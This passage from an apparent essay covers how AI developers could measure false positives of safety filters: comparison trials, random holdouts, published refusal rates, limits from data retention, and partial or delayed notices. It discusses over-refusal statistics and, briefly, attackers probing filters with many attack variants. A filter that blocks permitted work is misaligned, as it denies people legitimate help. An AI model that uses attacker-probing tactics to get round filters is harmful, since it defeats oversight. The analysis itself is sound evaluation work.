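This trial is most useful for comparing two filters, because reviewers need to read only the requests on which they disagree. Suppose a new filter would flag 3,000 requests in the invented service, including 2,600 that the old one also flagged:

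| | Permitted | Prohibited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old filter flags it | 2,254 | 46 | 2,300 |
| Only the new filter flags it | 360 | 40 | 400 |

The new filter removes 2,254 of the old filter's false positives and adds 360, so it has 1,894 fewer. It misses 46 prohibited requests that the old filter caught and catches 40 that the old filter missed, so it has six more misses. The developer can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of misses, because prohibited requests that both filters let through don't affect it.

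Those figures depend on the accuracy of the reviewers' labels, and reviewers can still misjudge a user's purpose or miss errors they share. The trial also can't measure the harm of a weakened answer, because the new filter hasn't weakened any. It doesn't show how people will react once the filter starts to act. Honest users may reword their questions, and attackers will look for ways around it.

### Releasing a random share of flagged requests

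In a holdout like Stripe's, a request that the service releases with probability p stands for 1/p requests in the estimate:

estimated false positives = Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum covers the released requests, where yᵢ is 1 if request i turns out to be permitted and 0 if it is prohibited, and pᵢ is its chance of release. With a 2% holdout, each released request counts as 50. The invented service would release about 98 of its 4,900 flagged requests. About 80 of those would be permitted, which gives an estimate of 80 × 50 = 4,000 permitted requests among those flagged.

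If the developer refuses to release the most dangerous-looking requests, the estimate doesn't cover them. Even at 2%, the estimate could easily be off by 870 in either direction.

With the same holdout, the model would answer about 18 prohibited requests. If the million requests are one week's traffic, that's more than 900 a year. Stripe could budget for the fraud it let through, but one answer that helps someone make a biological weapon could cause harm too great to budget for. The developer would also have chosen to release that answer after its own filter had identified the danger.

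The developer would learn much less from this than Stripe did, because nobody notifies an AI company when someone misuses an answer. Reviewers would still have to read the 98 requests to label them, and they could do that without the model answering any.

Unlike an audit, a holdout lets the developer estimate some of the harm that the intervention does, such as how many more people give up on their task, by comparing people who got the full answer with people who got the weaker one. The developer may also learn about a user's purpose from later messages, though people can lie. A holdout could be worth running for mild risks, such as those in the emotional messages that OpenAI rerouted, if the developer first excludes anyone who might be in danger.

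Companies already exempt some verified users from certain filters. A developer could still run the filter on those users' requests, without letting it act, and count how many it flags. The developer already knows something about who these users are and why they ask, so most of the flagged requests would be for legitimate work. Verified users aren't a random sample, though, and a graduate student without a verified employer may ask quite different questions.

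### What developers have measured

Anthropic has published several rates from real traffic, but has often counted every refusal as a false positive. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and calls this a substantial false-positive rate.

| Filter | Published figure | Counted out of | Labels for the individual flags |
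|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons prototype, 2025 | About 44% refused | Claude.ai traffic | None reported |
| Improved weapons filter, 2025 | About 1.74% false positives | Claude.ai traffic | None reported |
| Chemical weapons filter, 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals | 5,000 random conversations | None reported |
| Filter for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026 | 0.05% flagged | A month of queries | None reported |
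| Fable 5 at launch, 2026 | Less than 5% triggered a filter | Sessions | None reported |

Treating every refusal as a mistake is reasonable when a filter refuses 44% of traffic, since hardly any of the refused requests can be about weapons. It's much less reasonable when the filter refuses 0.05%, or 500 requests per million. If 100 requests per million were prohibited and the filter caught them all, a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

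The flag rate also depends on the denominator. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives the figure as a share of sessions. If each session had 20 requests and flags occurred independently, flags in 5% of sessions would correspond to flags on about 0.26% of requests.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier figure of 0.38%, but that figure comes from only about 19 extra refusals, in a different sample and under different rules. In their fairer comparison of four designs, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production queries, so the new filter cut refusals by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

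Some newer comparisons have no numbers. For example, Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, and OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic".

OpenAI has published results on labeled cases, including 37.1% precision for the GPT-5.3-Codex filter, but those cases were chosen to be hard. The GPT-6 Astra card likewise warns that error rates on its difficult production examples don't represent average traffic. The Astra tests also run the main model without its safeguards, so they can't measure how often a separate filter interferes.

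Anthropic's figures therefore describe ordinary traffic but lack labels, while OpenAI's labeled figures don't describe ordinary traffic. A random audit of live flags would provide labels for ordinary traffic, but neither company appears to have published one.

Outside tests with harmless questions, like the one by Vals AI, can partly replace user reports when blocks are visible. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a similar test, warns that Anthropic can change the filter without changing the model, so the results describe only the filter as it was when tested.

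### When the developer can't read the request

All these audits work only if someone at the company is allowed to read the requests. For business customers covered by Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged the content. This process suits an audit of flags fairly well, but a search for misses is harder to justify because it means reading conversations that nothing has flagged.

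Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their requests or answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible organisations can temporarily use Fable 5.2 this way, but the filters still act on all their traffic. Anthropic can count the flags but can't later read the flagged traffic.

OpenAI has tested a system that looks for patterns of misuse without showing staff the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that when the system flags something, staff receive only a limited signal about the type of activity. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant material.

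Under such terms, a hidden intervention could leave a false positive undiscovered, because the developer can't review the request and the customer doesn't know there is anything to share. These customers include banks, law firms and healthcare companies, whose staff may have unusual but legitimate reasons for their questions. Leaving them out of the audit creates the same kind of gap that Hotmail created by deleting some mail before its volunteers could label it.

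One solution, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is to send monitoring alerts directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. Anthropic says human review still helps confirm misuse and clear false positives. A hospital's security team can ask a pharmacist why she needed the information, which Anthropic's reviewers can't do.

The announcement doesn't describe a way for customers to tell the developer whether an alert was correct. Marking each alert "correct" or "wrong" would give the developer a label while revealing little private information. Customers might mark too many alerts "wrong" to protect their access, so the developer would still need to check a few cases with their permission.

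### Partial and delayed notices

A developer that doesn't want to announce every intervention can still keep some of the feedback. It could notify a random tenth of the people it flags and count each report ten times. In the invented service, 400 honest users would get a notice or label and about 18 would report the mistake, so the developer would estimate that full notice would produce 180 reports. But chance could easily move that estimate by 40, and most faults affecting only a few people would go unreported. Partial notice also wouldn't hide much from a persistent attacker, who would have a 90% chance of getting at least one notice after 22 flagged requests.

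Delayed notices slow attackers who test one attack after another. If each notice arrived two weeks late, an attacker who waited for every result could try about 26 versions a year. But an attacker who sent hundreds of versions at once would have all the results in two weeks. Honest users would have relied on the weakened answers in the meantime and might not remember why they asked. A delayed notice should therefore identify the exact request, unlike the warning that left a Codex user defending a whole day's work. It must also arrive while the developer still has the data, which for Anthropic's most capable models usually means within 30 days.

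Notices to verified users reveal less to attackers, as long as the verification works. The developer already knows something about what these users are authorised to do, and the users can explain technical mistakes that a general reviewer would overlook. I don't expect their reports to reveal much about faults that affect students, hobbyists or small companies.

Published totals reveal even less about any particular request. For each category, a developer could publish the number of flags, the number it reviewed at random and the share of those that reviewers found to be wrong. This would take little work for a narrow filter like Fable 5's original safeguard for frontier AI development. In the invented service, that filter would produce 300 flags, which one person could review in 25 hours. Outsiders could then see whether "very few false positives" was true by the developer's own standards,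 but a graduate student whose code the filter had made worse would still not know to check it.
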